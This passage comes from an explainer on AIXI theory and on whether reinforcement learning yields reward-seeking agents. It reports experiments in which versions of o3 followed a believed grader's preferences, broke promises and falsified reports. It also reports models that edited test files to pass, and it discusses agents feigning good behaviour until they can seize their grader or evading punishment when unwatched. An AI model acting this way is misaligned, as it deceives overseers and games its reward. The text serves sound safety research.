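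Turner applied the argument to AIXI, writing that it is "explicitly a reward-maximizer" but, to Turner's knowledge, not the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. On this view, proofs about how AIXI treats its reward have little relevance to trained systems.

The three premises show that training with reward need not produce a reward-seeker. Turner drew a stronger conclusion, that reward will usually be at most a secondary motive. This stronger conclusion depends on how often reward fails to match success at the task during training, and on whether the network can represent reward.

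### Imperfect rewards favour reward-seeking

Paul Christiano replied that in almost any real training process, trying to complete the task and trying to get reward will sometimes lead to different actions. Graders make mistakes, and building one that never did would take extraordinary care. A network that understands its situation well will therefore receive more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Christiano expects gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, to select for that way of choosing over time. He gives little weight to the observation that people don't single-mindedly pursue reward, because much more goes on in a human brain than reinforcement learning.

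A small calculation shows how this reply bears on Turner's second premise. Suppose a network can either try to complete the task or predict what the grader will reward and do that. Both strategies earn a reward of 1 in most episodes, but in a few the grader is faulty and only the second earns anything. The network chooses between them using stored preferences, which REINFORCE updates with a step size of 1, averaging over many episodes each time. The table gives the number of updates before the network chooses the second strategy more than half the time.

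| Episodes with a faulty grader | Network starts by predicting reward 1 time in 100 | Network starts by predicting reward 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | About 2,700 updates | About 25 million |
| 0.1 percent | About 54,000 | About 500 million |
| None | Never | Never |

Any fault in the grader favours reward-seeking in the long run, as Christiano argues. But how long this takes depends heavily on how likely the network is to think about reward at the start, because updates cannot strengthen thoughts it never has.

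Turner's robot example assumed a network that starts with no idea of reward. Developers now usually begin with a language model trained to predict a vast amount of text, including text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. In 2025, Turner conceded that the original argument had missed this. Pretraining makes thoughts about reward possible from the start of reinforcement learning, and training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". Turner now treats whether trained agents come to seek reward as an empirical question.

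The calculation leaves out other ways to earn the extra reward. A network could learn to complete the task except where the tests look broken in a certain way, and do as well as a reward-seeker without thinking about reward. It could also have some unrelated goal and satisfy the grader only to keep training from changing that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training, with no particular reason to expect it over the others. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger as a case against a simple wish to complete the task than as a prediction of reward-seeking.

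### Inner misalignment and the AIXI model

A trained system is *inner misaligned* if its goal differs from the one its training rewarded. AIXI can't be, because its goal is part of its definition. A commenter on Wyeth's 2026 post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* made this the main objection to using AIXI in alignment work. A model that assumes its agent has the intended objective can't explain how a real agent might acquire a different one.

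Wyeth accepts that reinforcement learning produces a policy with no explicit planning to inspect, but thinks AIXI has something close to inner misalignment. AIXI has to learn where its reward comes from, and a bad prior can keep it believing a badly wrong explanation. It would then seem to an observer to be pursuing the wrong goal. Another participant said that researchers first thought of inner misalignment in the AIXI framework, and doubted that it was likely to be a problem for very advanced agents.

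The two faults are similar, but they respond differently to evidence. Suppose AIXI keeps pulling a red lever because it wrongly believes that only red levers give reward. If it sees a blue lever give more, it switches. A network that has come to value red levers for their own sake may see the same thing, correctly predict more reward from the blue lever, and keep pulling the red one. AIXI's definition rules out this second case. A utility function that counts red pulls could describe the network's behavior, but the theory doesn't explain why training would produce that function.

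### Wyeth's case for reward-seeking

Wyeth also argued in the discussion that capable trained systems probably will pursue reward. Developers train them on a very wide range of tasks, with several large changes of setting during training, and all those tasks have reward in common. An agent that pursued something else would have had many chances to lose reward as a result. Wyeth concluded that if networks generalise well, they should in the limit generalise somewhat like AIXI.

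Unlike AIXI, today's models mostly do not receive reward while they work. Reward changes their weights during training and is absent afterwards. Wyeth expects this difference to shrink, because companies want models that work on tasks for weeks and keep learning as they go. Such a model would be updated many times during a single task and might infer from the updates how well it was doing. Its developers might also show it the rewards.

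He lists three ways in which a system could still stop pursuing reward, or never start:

- The move from training to use changes how rewards affect the system, or ends their effect, so the aim it learned in training no longer makes sense.
- The system becomes much more intelligent, reflects on itself and stops caring about reward. It might realise that reward is just another part of the physical world, then go on collecting it to appear well behaved until it has a chance to act.
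- The system always preferred a proxy, meaning something that went along with reward throughout training. A new year, a new president or a very strange prompt then separates the two.

After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the second possibility less seriously, and the third less seriously still. He asks why a change of date should disrupt a system's goal but not its abilities. If a network's skills carry over to the new year, one might expect its pursuit of reward to carry over too. He remains unsure about the first two possibilities, and says that his doubts about whether there is a problem don't justify acting as if there were none.

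The comparison with abilities is weaker than it looks, because training doesn't correct goals as reliably as skills. A network that can't program loses reward on every programming task, so training keeps correcting it. A network whose goal is to pass tests loses no reward if passing tests always brings reward during training. Its skills may then carry over perfectly to a situation where passing tests and getting reward require different actions, and it will use them to pass the tests. Broad training supports Wyeth's case only if it includes situations where the proxy and reward favour different actions. Very broad training probably rules out many simple proxies, such as the colour of a lever, but it may do little to rule out "do what the user asked".

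### The dispute over convergence to AIXI

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped to start, said in its launch announcement in July 2026 that it believes agents which learn continually over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It added that this claim needs more rigour, and that its founders are unsure what path the convergence would take or how close it would come. It also listed open problems, such as how limits on computation interact with a preference for simple hypotheses. Wyeth provisionally holds the more modest position that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

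A commenter on the announcement objected that it conflates a theoretical claim with a practical one. Somebody could plausibly define a sequence of long-horizon learners that approaches AIXI, but the commenter saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually build, with the training methods they use, form such a sequence.

The objection rests on the purpose of reward. AIXI solves the problem of collecting as much reward as possible, taking the reward as given, whereas developers in practice use reward to signal the behaviour they want. The distinction hardly matters in a computer game that the agent is too weak to cheat, because the developers want a high score, but it matters a great deal for a stronger agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that advanced reward maximisers would interfere with their reward. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because the problem such agents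 solve does not require reward to signal anything.

On this view, the better model is an *assistance game*, in which an agent tries to help a person without being sure what that person wants. The agent treats the person's feedback as evidence about the goal. Cohen and colleagues (2022) also consider this setting and conclude that an agent might still intervene because its evidence reaches it through hardware. The commenter replies that people also know they see the world through their senses, and still learn what others want.

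The commenter also offers an explanation for why developers pretrain a model on text and then train it with reward in separate episodes, through a fairly secure channel. Episodes make the behaviour easier to judge, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how what the model learns will generalise. In the commenter's view, developers keep using this combination because it conveys what people want reasonably well, and they would move to longer horizons and continual learning only if those methods also did so.

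This is a good argument about which systems companies will choose to build, as long as they can tell when the signal has stopped working. But a reward-seeker behaves well when it expects its grader to approve of good behaviour, so from outside it seems to be responding to the signal as intended. Developers could therefore lengthen the agent's horizon gradually and see nothing wrong until it could control the grader. The commenter asks for a model of roughly this sequence, in which each agent does better at the assistance game than the last, until one stops responding to the signal as people intended. Without such a model, neither side has shown where current training leads.

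In the same discussion, a member of the lab called language models the best known approximation to AIXI. The comparison is strongest for prediction, where pretrained models and AIXI's mixture serve a similar purpose. The disagreement is about how trained systems choose actions, which predictive skill does not determine.

### Testing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can study the choices of existing models by changing the models' beliefs about reward. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI tried this on several versions of OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Turner's definition concerns only an agent's choices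 and does not require the agent to represent reward.

Some models reason about graders openly. A late version of o3, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray metadata describing a grader that favoured even numbers, and answered 4. But a model can also act on such beliefs without writing them down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is not a reliable test either, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and side with the user because it thinks the test rewards doing so.

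Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. The documents described what various parties prefer and never showed a model acting on those preferences. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second copy of the model read the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

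gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when leadership prefers them).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows leadership has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The opposing preference is needed because models otherwise assume that the parties agree, which made results misleading in early trials that used documents about a single party. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code and concluded that leadership must want it too.

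They applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run, without the safety training that a released model receives. The tests covered three matters of coding style and compared how far the models followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader more as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on simple Python problems, but results were mixed on some of the more complicated tasks.

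A second experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, when it could complete its task only by using that tool. Half the models had read that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other half had read the opposite. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
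|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. A model devoted to finishing its tasks should have gone on breaking the promise whatever the grader liked, and one devoted to honesty should have kept it both times. The figures of 9 and 87 percent show that the late model mostly did neither.

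Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. It mostly identified which party a model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing tests and that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after that training from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

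An agent can cheat without seeking reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a boat in a computer game that learned to circle for points instead of finishing its race. The boat collected unintended reward without any concept of reward. A reward-seeker can also behave as intended, for example by declining to cheat because it expects the grader to notice.

The o3 results count against Turner's forecast but fit the mechanism in Turner's argument. Turner said that the most direct route to a reward optimiser starts with a network that already acts for the sake of reward, which a pretrained model can do. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Thinking about the grader had evidently helped it earn reward, as Christiano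 predicted.

The experiment tests for planning in much the same way as the devaluation tests on rats. The documents changed what the model believed about reward without rewarding any action, so the resulting change in behaviour is evidence against a fixed habit. But a model following a rule such as "find out what the grader likes and do it" would produce the same results without comparing long-term plans. AIXI would deliberately fail one test if that let it pass two more later, and none of these tasks offered such a trade. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, though the two might act very differently once nobody was grading them.

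The upward trend also comes from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its training with automatically checked rewards. The result is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers, but it is weak evidence that Olmo lacks the tendency. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only reflect a poor set-up.

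### Why variety in training matters

Turner suggested in 2022 that a broad curriculum might favour reward-seeking, because solving mazes and writing sonnets would both strengthen it, while a habit specific to one task would be strengthened only by that task. As a rough illustration, suppose training lasts 10,000 episodes, and the network initially seeks reward in 1 episode in 100 and relies on a task-specific habit in the rest. It then practises reward-seeking in about 100 episodes, however many tasks there are. It practises each task-specific habit in 990 episodes if there are 10 tasks, but in only about one if there are 10,000.

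In this count, reward-seeking gets more practice than any single habit once there are about 100 tasks. If the network starts by thinking about reward a tenth as often, about ten times as many tasks are needed. The post *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more careful mathematical model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even from a low starting probability. The effect occurs only if practice at predicting reward on one task helps on others.

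Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a general framework for such effects in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their method, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

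Doing what the user intends also works across many environments, so variety in training favours it too. Turner likewise argued that a broad curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. Variety therefore explains why training might replace narrow habits with a general aim, while errors in the grader favour reward over the user's intentions as that aim. Developers who add many new tasks with careless graders increase both pressures.

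The framework describes how common a trait becomes, not how a network with that trait decides, so it could predict a rise in reward-seeking without predicting anything like AIXI's planning. Suppose training is split into episodes, and an action gives up 0.1 of reward in this episode to gain 1 in the next. If each update uses only the return from its own episode, the action counts as a loss of 0.1, and training makes it rarer. AIXI with a long horizon would take it. Episodic training therefore favours reward-seekers that care about the current episode, and pressure towards longer plans would come mainly from the longer tasks and continual learning that AIXI Labs has in mind.

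## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what can be

To choose an action, AIXI has to search a tree of possible futures and weight each one by a sum over programs. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, each step multiplies the number of futures by four, so there are about a million at ten steps and a trillion at twenty. That number is still finite, so a faster computer can search further ahead. The sum over programs is a harder obstacle, because no computer can calculate it exactly, however long it runs, even for a history of two steps.

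### The halting problem inside the mixture

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Anyone who could compute the mixture ξ exactly could use it to answer this question.

For any program q, we can build an environment program that gives a reward of 0.5, runs q, and gives a second reward of 0.5 only if q finishes. If this environment program is ℓ bits long, its weight is 2^(−ℓ). If we knew the exact probability that ξ assigns to two rewards of 0.5, we could run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that had output both rewards. Eventually the total would be less than 2^(−ℓ) below that probability. If the environment program had not given its second reward by then, it never would, because its weight would push the total above the probability. We would then know whether q finishes.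 No program can determine this for every q, so no program can compute ξ.

Sterkenburg describes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. A program can simulate the predictor and always output something other than what it predicts, which produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Solomonoff's mixture does learn every computable sequence, so it can't be computable.

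*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI's actions are also incomputable, even though choosing an action doesn't require computing an exact probability. Suppose a program could produce AIXI's actions. Another program could then simulate AIXI and run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after it does anything else. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some positive weight w. AIXI always follows its own policy, so it keeps receiving 0, and the return it expects converges to 0. But under the mixture, the value of doing something else is always at least w, so AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

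For any one lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table, and some program contains it. The theorem means that no single program produces the right table for every lifetime.

### Approximations that never announce they are finished

The running total for a history can only rise as more programs reproduce it. A prediction divides one such total by another, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the agent has pulled the safe lever once, and a computer is estimating the chance that the risky lever will pay 1. At first, only G's program, with a weight of 1/4, has reproduced the safe payment, so the estimate is 1. When H's program, which has a weight of 1/2 and predicts a different risky payment, also reproduces the safe payment, the estimate falls to 1/3. If a slower program with a weight of 1/8 then reproduces the safe payment and makes the same prediction as G's program, the estimate rises to 3/7.

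The estimates converge to the right value, but the program can't compute how close they are. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called *limit computable*. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but that no program can approximate them using estimates that only rise or only fall.

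Limit computability is one level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks questions by how many nested open-ended searches they involve. One search is enough to find out that a program finishes, because we can run it and wait. To find out that a program writes percepts forever, we would have to check for every n that it eventually writes its nth percept, and each check is itself an open-ended search.

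The level Δ₁ contains the computable functions, and Δ₂ contains the limit-computable ones. An ordinary computer cannot approximate functions beyond Δ₂. Functions in Δ₃ would be limit computable for a machine with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question. Functions in Δ₄ would require a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable policy exists at the following levels.

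| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with a discount, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with a discount, counting every reward received | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIμ, which knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

These are upper limits on the difficulty. Leike and Hutter also proved that, under the original definition with a discount, even ε-optimal AIXI is outside Δ₂ for some universal machines. Their lower limits for the other versions are weaker and don't establish that exact AIXI needs Δ₃.

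### Ties between actions

Exact optimality requires an extra level because of ties. With two pulls left and a weight of 1/3 on G, both levers in the two-lever world are worth exactly 1. A program that approximates their values might get 0.98 and 1.01, then 1.003 and 0.999, and the order might keep switching forever. If the tie-breaking rule selects the safe lever, the program has to establish that the two values are equal, which no finite number of estimates can show. If the values differ slightly, the estimates eventually settle into the right order, but this may take arbitrarily long.

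An agent can avoid the problem by accepting a small loss. Suppose it keeps its current choice until another lever looks better by more than 0.01. Once its estimates are within 0.002 of their final values, it can switch at most once more, and its final choice is within 0.02 of the best. The agent still doesn't know when it has made its final choice. Leike and Hutter add that the permitted loss can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, so an agent loses little by settling for ε-optimality.

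The infinite horizon adds another level of incomputability under the original definition, which counts only rewards in histories that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues forever without giving any more. Under the original definition, the agent picks the tiny reward. If the agent instead counts every reward it receives, it sensibly picks the reward of 1, and computing its choice doesn't require determining which environments last forever.

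Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it. ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable when every reward is counted. So is a version of the exploring agent BayesExp that they constructed, which is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

Leike and Hutter found that removing the programs that write only finitely many symbols can make the mixture harder to compute. Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026) gives an algorithm that repairs such programs rather than removing them. The algorithm checks each program's predictions in stages and requires them to form a consistent probability distribution. If a program's predictions are inconsistent or it stops producing them, the algorithm keeps those it has already made and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. This produces a limit-computable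 mixture of all the computable probability distributions, which Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured to be impossible.

An AIXI built on such a mixture would never consider a history that stops, so the two definitions of its return would agree. Its predictions would still be only limit computable, as they are for the usual mixture. The usual mixture predicts some sequences better, so the new one is not a strict improvement. Wyeth and Hutter's *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* (June 2026) extends the hierarchy to functions of real numbers, which helps with the sums and products in a value calculation but doesn't change the levels in the table.

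### AIXItl and its proofs

One way to get a computable agent is to restrict the mixture to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t units of time. Hutter considered this but found it unsatisfying. The agent would be at least as good as any brute-force planner with the same limits, but a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

Hutter's model AIXItl searches over complete policies. At each step, it runs every program of at most l bits for at most time t. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

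This would favor programs with inflated estimates, so AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overstates its expected return under ξ. With three pulls left and G at 1/3, one program might recommend the risky lever and output a value of 5/3, while another recommends the safe lever and outputs a value of 3. The true value of the safe lever is 3/2, so no valid proof exists for the second program, and AIXItl follows the first. AIXItl searches for proofs by checking every string up to a chosen length before it takes its first action.

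Each step then takes time of order t · 2^l. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and each runs for one second, a single decision takes about 4 × 10²² years. The search for proofs usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) shows how to remove the factor 2^l, but the method adds an even larger fixed running time.

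By AIXItl's optimality theorem, no program within its limits on length, time and proof can justify a higher expected reward than the program AIXItl selects. The theorem compares justified estimates, not rewards actually earned, so a program that performs very well but can't prove anything about its expected reward gets no credit. Hutter acknowledges that good policies of this kind may exist. He also notes that control can pass from one program to another at any step, so a program may have to continue a strategy it would not have started, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game. The theorem is valuable mainly as proof that a computable agent of this generality exists.

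### MC-AIXI-CTW

The first practical approximation of AIXI was not universal. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) replaced both computationally demanding parts of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, also called MC-AIXI, later served as the baseline in the tests of Self-AIXI and AIQI.

It replaces the sum over programs with *context tree weighting*, a method from data compression. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and different trees look back by different amounts. At each node, the method gives half the weight to predicting from the counts collected there and half to looking one bit further back. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper from the same project, shows that this rule computes an exact Bayesian average over all trees up to a chosen depth, with less weight on larger trees. More than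 200 billion trees have a depth of at most six, but the program never has to list them. Its memory use grows roughly in proportion to the depth and the length of the history.

MC-AIXI samples possible futures at random instead of searching the full planning tree, and it concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. It can therefore plan with a few hundred simulated futures where an exhaustive search would need millions.

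MC-AIXI was tested on small games and mazes. It predicts with a context tree, which uses only a fixed number of the most recent bits, so it would never learn to predict the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. The programs that approximate Self-AIXI and AIQI also use context trees, so they have the same weakness.

### Learned predictors and where their errors go

Neural networks are a more scalable way to approximate the mixture. When a network trains on sequences from many environments, chosen in proportion to their prior weights, the Bayesian mixture of those environments has the lowest possible prediction loss, so training pushes the network towards it. In practice, the trained network's loss remains above that minimum by some number of bits, η.

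Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this shortfall matters. In an environment of weight w, the network's total squared error over all time is at most about

1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

If η is 0.01 bits, the limit is about 3.4 for an environment with weight 1/8 and about 11,500 for one with weight 2^(−20). The exact mixture's limit for the second environment is 14.

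The large number isn't just a weakness of the proof, because a predictor with low training loss can still do badly in some environments. Suppose an environment always starts with a sequence that has a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture. A predictor could follow the mixture everywhere except after this sequence, where it tosses a coin for its next 10,000 predictions. Each replaced prediction adds at most a millionth of a bit to the training loss, so the total is at most 0.01 bits. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable environments allow errors of this size, but the weighted average of the extra error across all environments is only about η. They think this helps explain why models can score well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly in rare situations.

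An agent that acts on its predictions can make rare situations common. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that the rarity of an environment can multiply with the rarity of the agent's actions during training. Suppose the training data contain one pull each from many two-lever worlds, a third of which are G, and only one pull in 1,000 is of the risky lever. A model with a total error of 0.001 bits could be wrong by one bit about that lever, for instance by giving it an 85 percent chance of paying when the true chance is a third. A planner with one pull left would then choose the risky lever every time. Underestimating the chance would do no harm here, since the planner would choose the safe lever anyway, but planning selects for errors that make an action look good.

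Suwandi also gives conditions under which planning remains reliable. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's value is at most the chance of reaching actions that the plan takes more than c times as often as they appear in the training data, plus √(c · η · ln 2 / 2). If c is 10 and η is 0.0001, the second term is about 0.02. An error this small can still make the agent choose the worse of two plans with nearly equal values. The agent loses little expected reward, but the mistake could be serious if the choice is whether to hand control to a human mentor.

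These results assume that η is small for the relevant mixture. Nobody has shown this for a deployed language model, and Suwandi notes that theoretical comparisons between such models and Solomonoff induction don't show it either.

### Agents that must ration thought

*From AGI to ASI* calls the fact that AIXI isn't computable "the big crux". The objection is not only that AIXI is difficult to build, but also that a real agent has to make decisions AIXI never faces, such as how long to think.

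Suppose an agent in the two-lever world has time for ten pulls, and G has a weight of 1/3. The best plan, which starts with the risky lever, has an expected return of 6.33. If working this out takes as long as three pulls, only seven pulls remain, and the plan's expected return falls to 4.33. An agent that pulled the safe lever from the start, without thinking, would have earned 5. But deciding whether to think also takes time, so a bounded agent can't settle every such question by calculation. AIXI's definition assumes that thinking takes no time. AIXItl has a time limit, but its designer sets the limit in advance, and the agent spends as long on a trivial decision as on an important one.

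A bounded agent must also handle *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what it knows. Hutter's example of decryption shows that AIXI has very little of it. A common form of encryption uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. If AIXI receives the public number and an encrypted message, it needs hardly any further information to read the message, since a short program can find the primes by trying every possibility. The program is far too slow to be practical, but AIXI's definition ignores speed. A bounded agent may know the public number and still not know its factors.

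Ordinary probability theory helps little here because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* argues that Bayesian theory can describe more realistic agents if it allows only probabilities that a computer could calculate. This restriction is too weak to solve the problem, because calculating a probability could still take longer than the age of the universe.

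### Whether AIXI works as a limit

Hutter replies that a formal theory can be a great step towards solving a problem even if nobody can compute its answers. He sees AIXI as reducing artificial intelligence to a computational problem. In his view, agents approach AIXI as their computing power grows, and he expects AIXItl to converge to AIXI in some sense as its limits on length, time and proof increase.

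Sterkenburg objects to this kind of reply because an agent can't wait forever for its approximations to improve. It has to stop at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole method is computable, and by Putnam's argument there is some computable pattern that it never learns. If no program could make that decision, the method isn't usable. Larger budgets can therefore give a series of better predictors, but every predictor in the series fails on some pattern that the ideal would learn. Limit computability also doesn't guarantee any particular speed of convergence, and Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow.

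AIXI has no need to handle uncertainty about the results of long calculations, but every agent with finite computing power does. Suppose a lever always gives a reward of 1 if the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even, and 0 if it is odd. Once AIXI has learned this rule, it knows the reward before it first pulls the lever. An agent with a realistic computer should treat the two rewards as equally likely. A larger computer might reach this digit, but there will always be later digits that it can't reach. This logical uncertainty remains with any finite amount of computing power and disappears only in the limit, so studying AIXI alone won't explain how to handle it.

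AIXI's way of comparing plans is still useful to the smaller agent. If the other lever always gives a reward of 0.5, the agent faces the two-lever world with equal weights on G and H. With three pulls left, it should try the π lever for the same reason that AIXI tries the risky one. A single pull reveals the digit with far less computation than calculating it would take. The theory doesn't specify how a bounded agent should arrive at equal weights, or when calculating the digit would be worth the time.

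## An agent that stands outside its world

The second main objection to AIXI is that the model places the agent outside the world it acts in. Unlimited computing power would answer the first objection but not this one. A machine running an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that people could unplug, upgrade or crush, but AIXI's definition does not treat the agent as a physical part of its world.

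### The Cartesian boundary

In AIXI's model, the environment program reads actions and writes percepts, and nothing else passes between the agent and the world. The program does not have to specify what causes an action. For example, a program for the two-lever world specifies what happens if the agent pulls the risky lever, but not what made the agent pull it. Because actions are inputs, they add nothing to the program's length. The program also cannot change the rule by which AIXI picks its next action.

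In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. The line between the agent and its world is called the *Cartesian boundary*.

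In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, and she is smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can study and alter herself, and other things can alter her. Demski and Garrabrant think that AIXI explains how agents like Alexei work, but that nobody has a comparable theory for Emmy.

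The boundary does make it easy to define a choice, because AIXI can compare two actions by feeding each to the same programs. But Emmy's decision is itself a fact about her world, and knowing that fact can stop her from evaluating the alternatives. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and already knows that she will take the $10. The expected value of taking the $5 is an average over the cases in which she takes it. Those cases have probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero.

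Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action may not help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it always turns left. They also describe an agent that searches for proofs about its options and takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. AIXI avoids these mistakes because its programs accept every action as input, including the ones it never chooses.

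### The anvil argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other critics have argued that a physical approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. The argument has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts.
2. No such program represents the computation that chooses those actions, so none represents its destruction.
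3. AIXI therefore plans as though it will go on choosing actions whatever happens to its hardware.
4. So it sees no special cost in destroying that hardware.

The first step is true by definition. The second step is true of the exact computation, since AIXI isn't computable, so no program can contain it. But a program can contain the robot's camera, its motors and the box that houses its computer. It can also predict blank images and zero reward forever after an anvil lands on the box.

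The third step is correct too. AIXI's equation takes a maximum over actions at every future step, including the steps after the anvil falls. But if a program predicts zero reward for every action after that point, the maximum is also zero. The fourth step therefore doesn't follow from the other three. Whether AIXI expects to lose reward depends on how much weight it gives to programs that predict the loss.

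Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and could get one extra reward of 1 by taking its computer apart for spare parts. Let d be the weight of the programs that predict no reward once the dismantling starts, while the rest predict that the usual rewards will continue. With ten steps left, dismantling the computer has an expected return of 6(1 − d), compared with 5 for leaving it alone, so the agent goes ahead if d is below 1/6. With 100 steps left, it goes ahead only if d is below 1/51. If the parts would bring no extra reward, any positive d is enough to deter it. AIXI values information only as a means to later reward, so it wouldn't drop the anvil out of curiosity alone.

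Critics expect d to be small, because a program needs extra instructions to switch to silence at the right moment. Experience can't correct a d that is too small. The two kinds of program predict the same percepts until the anvil falls, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights before then, and afterwards no agent is left to update them. Dropping the anvil is like pulling the risky lever in the trap world T.

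### Teaching the agent that it can break

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob B debates several remedies with Xia, a fictional defender of the model. Xia first suggests a scanner that lets the agent read the state of its own transistors. Rob B replies that the agent could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still never consider that damage to its hardware might corrupt its memories. Xia then proposes an equivalent of pain, in which people lower the agent's reward as it approaches a danger. Rob B answers that this teaches the agent what its trainers think is deadly, so it would not expect a punishment for a danger they overlook. The agent might also suspect that a large reward at the foot of a cliff outweighs a mild punishment at the edge. And it could notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, then test the edge while nobody is watching. To prevent all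 this, the punishment it expects might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn.

Xia proposes starting the agent's life in a simulated hell, so that it would expect to return there if its body broke. Rob B doubts that this false belief would stay confined to one subject. If the belief did not frighten the agent away from harmless things, the agent would probably test it and find it false.

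A more promising idea is to let the agent watch other machines break. A short program could apply a single law to every camera, including AIXI's own, and predict a blank picture from any camera that an anvil hits. Seeing other robots crushed would then raise d. Rob B therefore goes too far in objecting that AIXI can't apply what it sees to itself because it doesn't regard itself as one machine among many. But AIXI still couldn't infer that an injury would change how it chooses. If a blow left the robot running but made it choose badly, AIXI's plans would still assume good choices at every later step.

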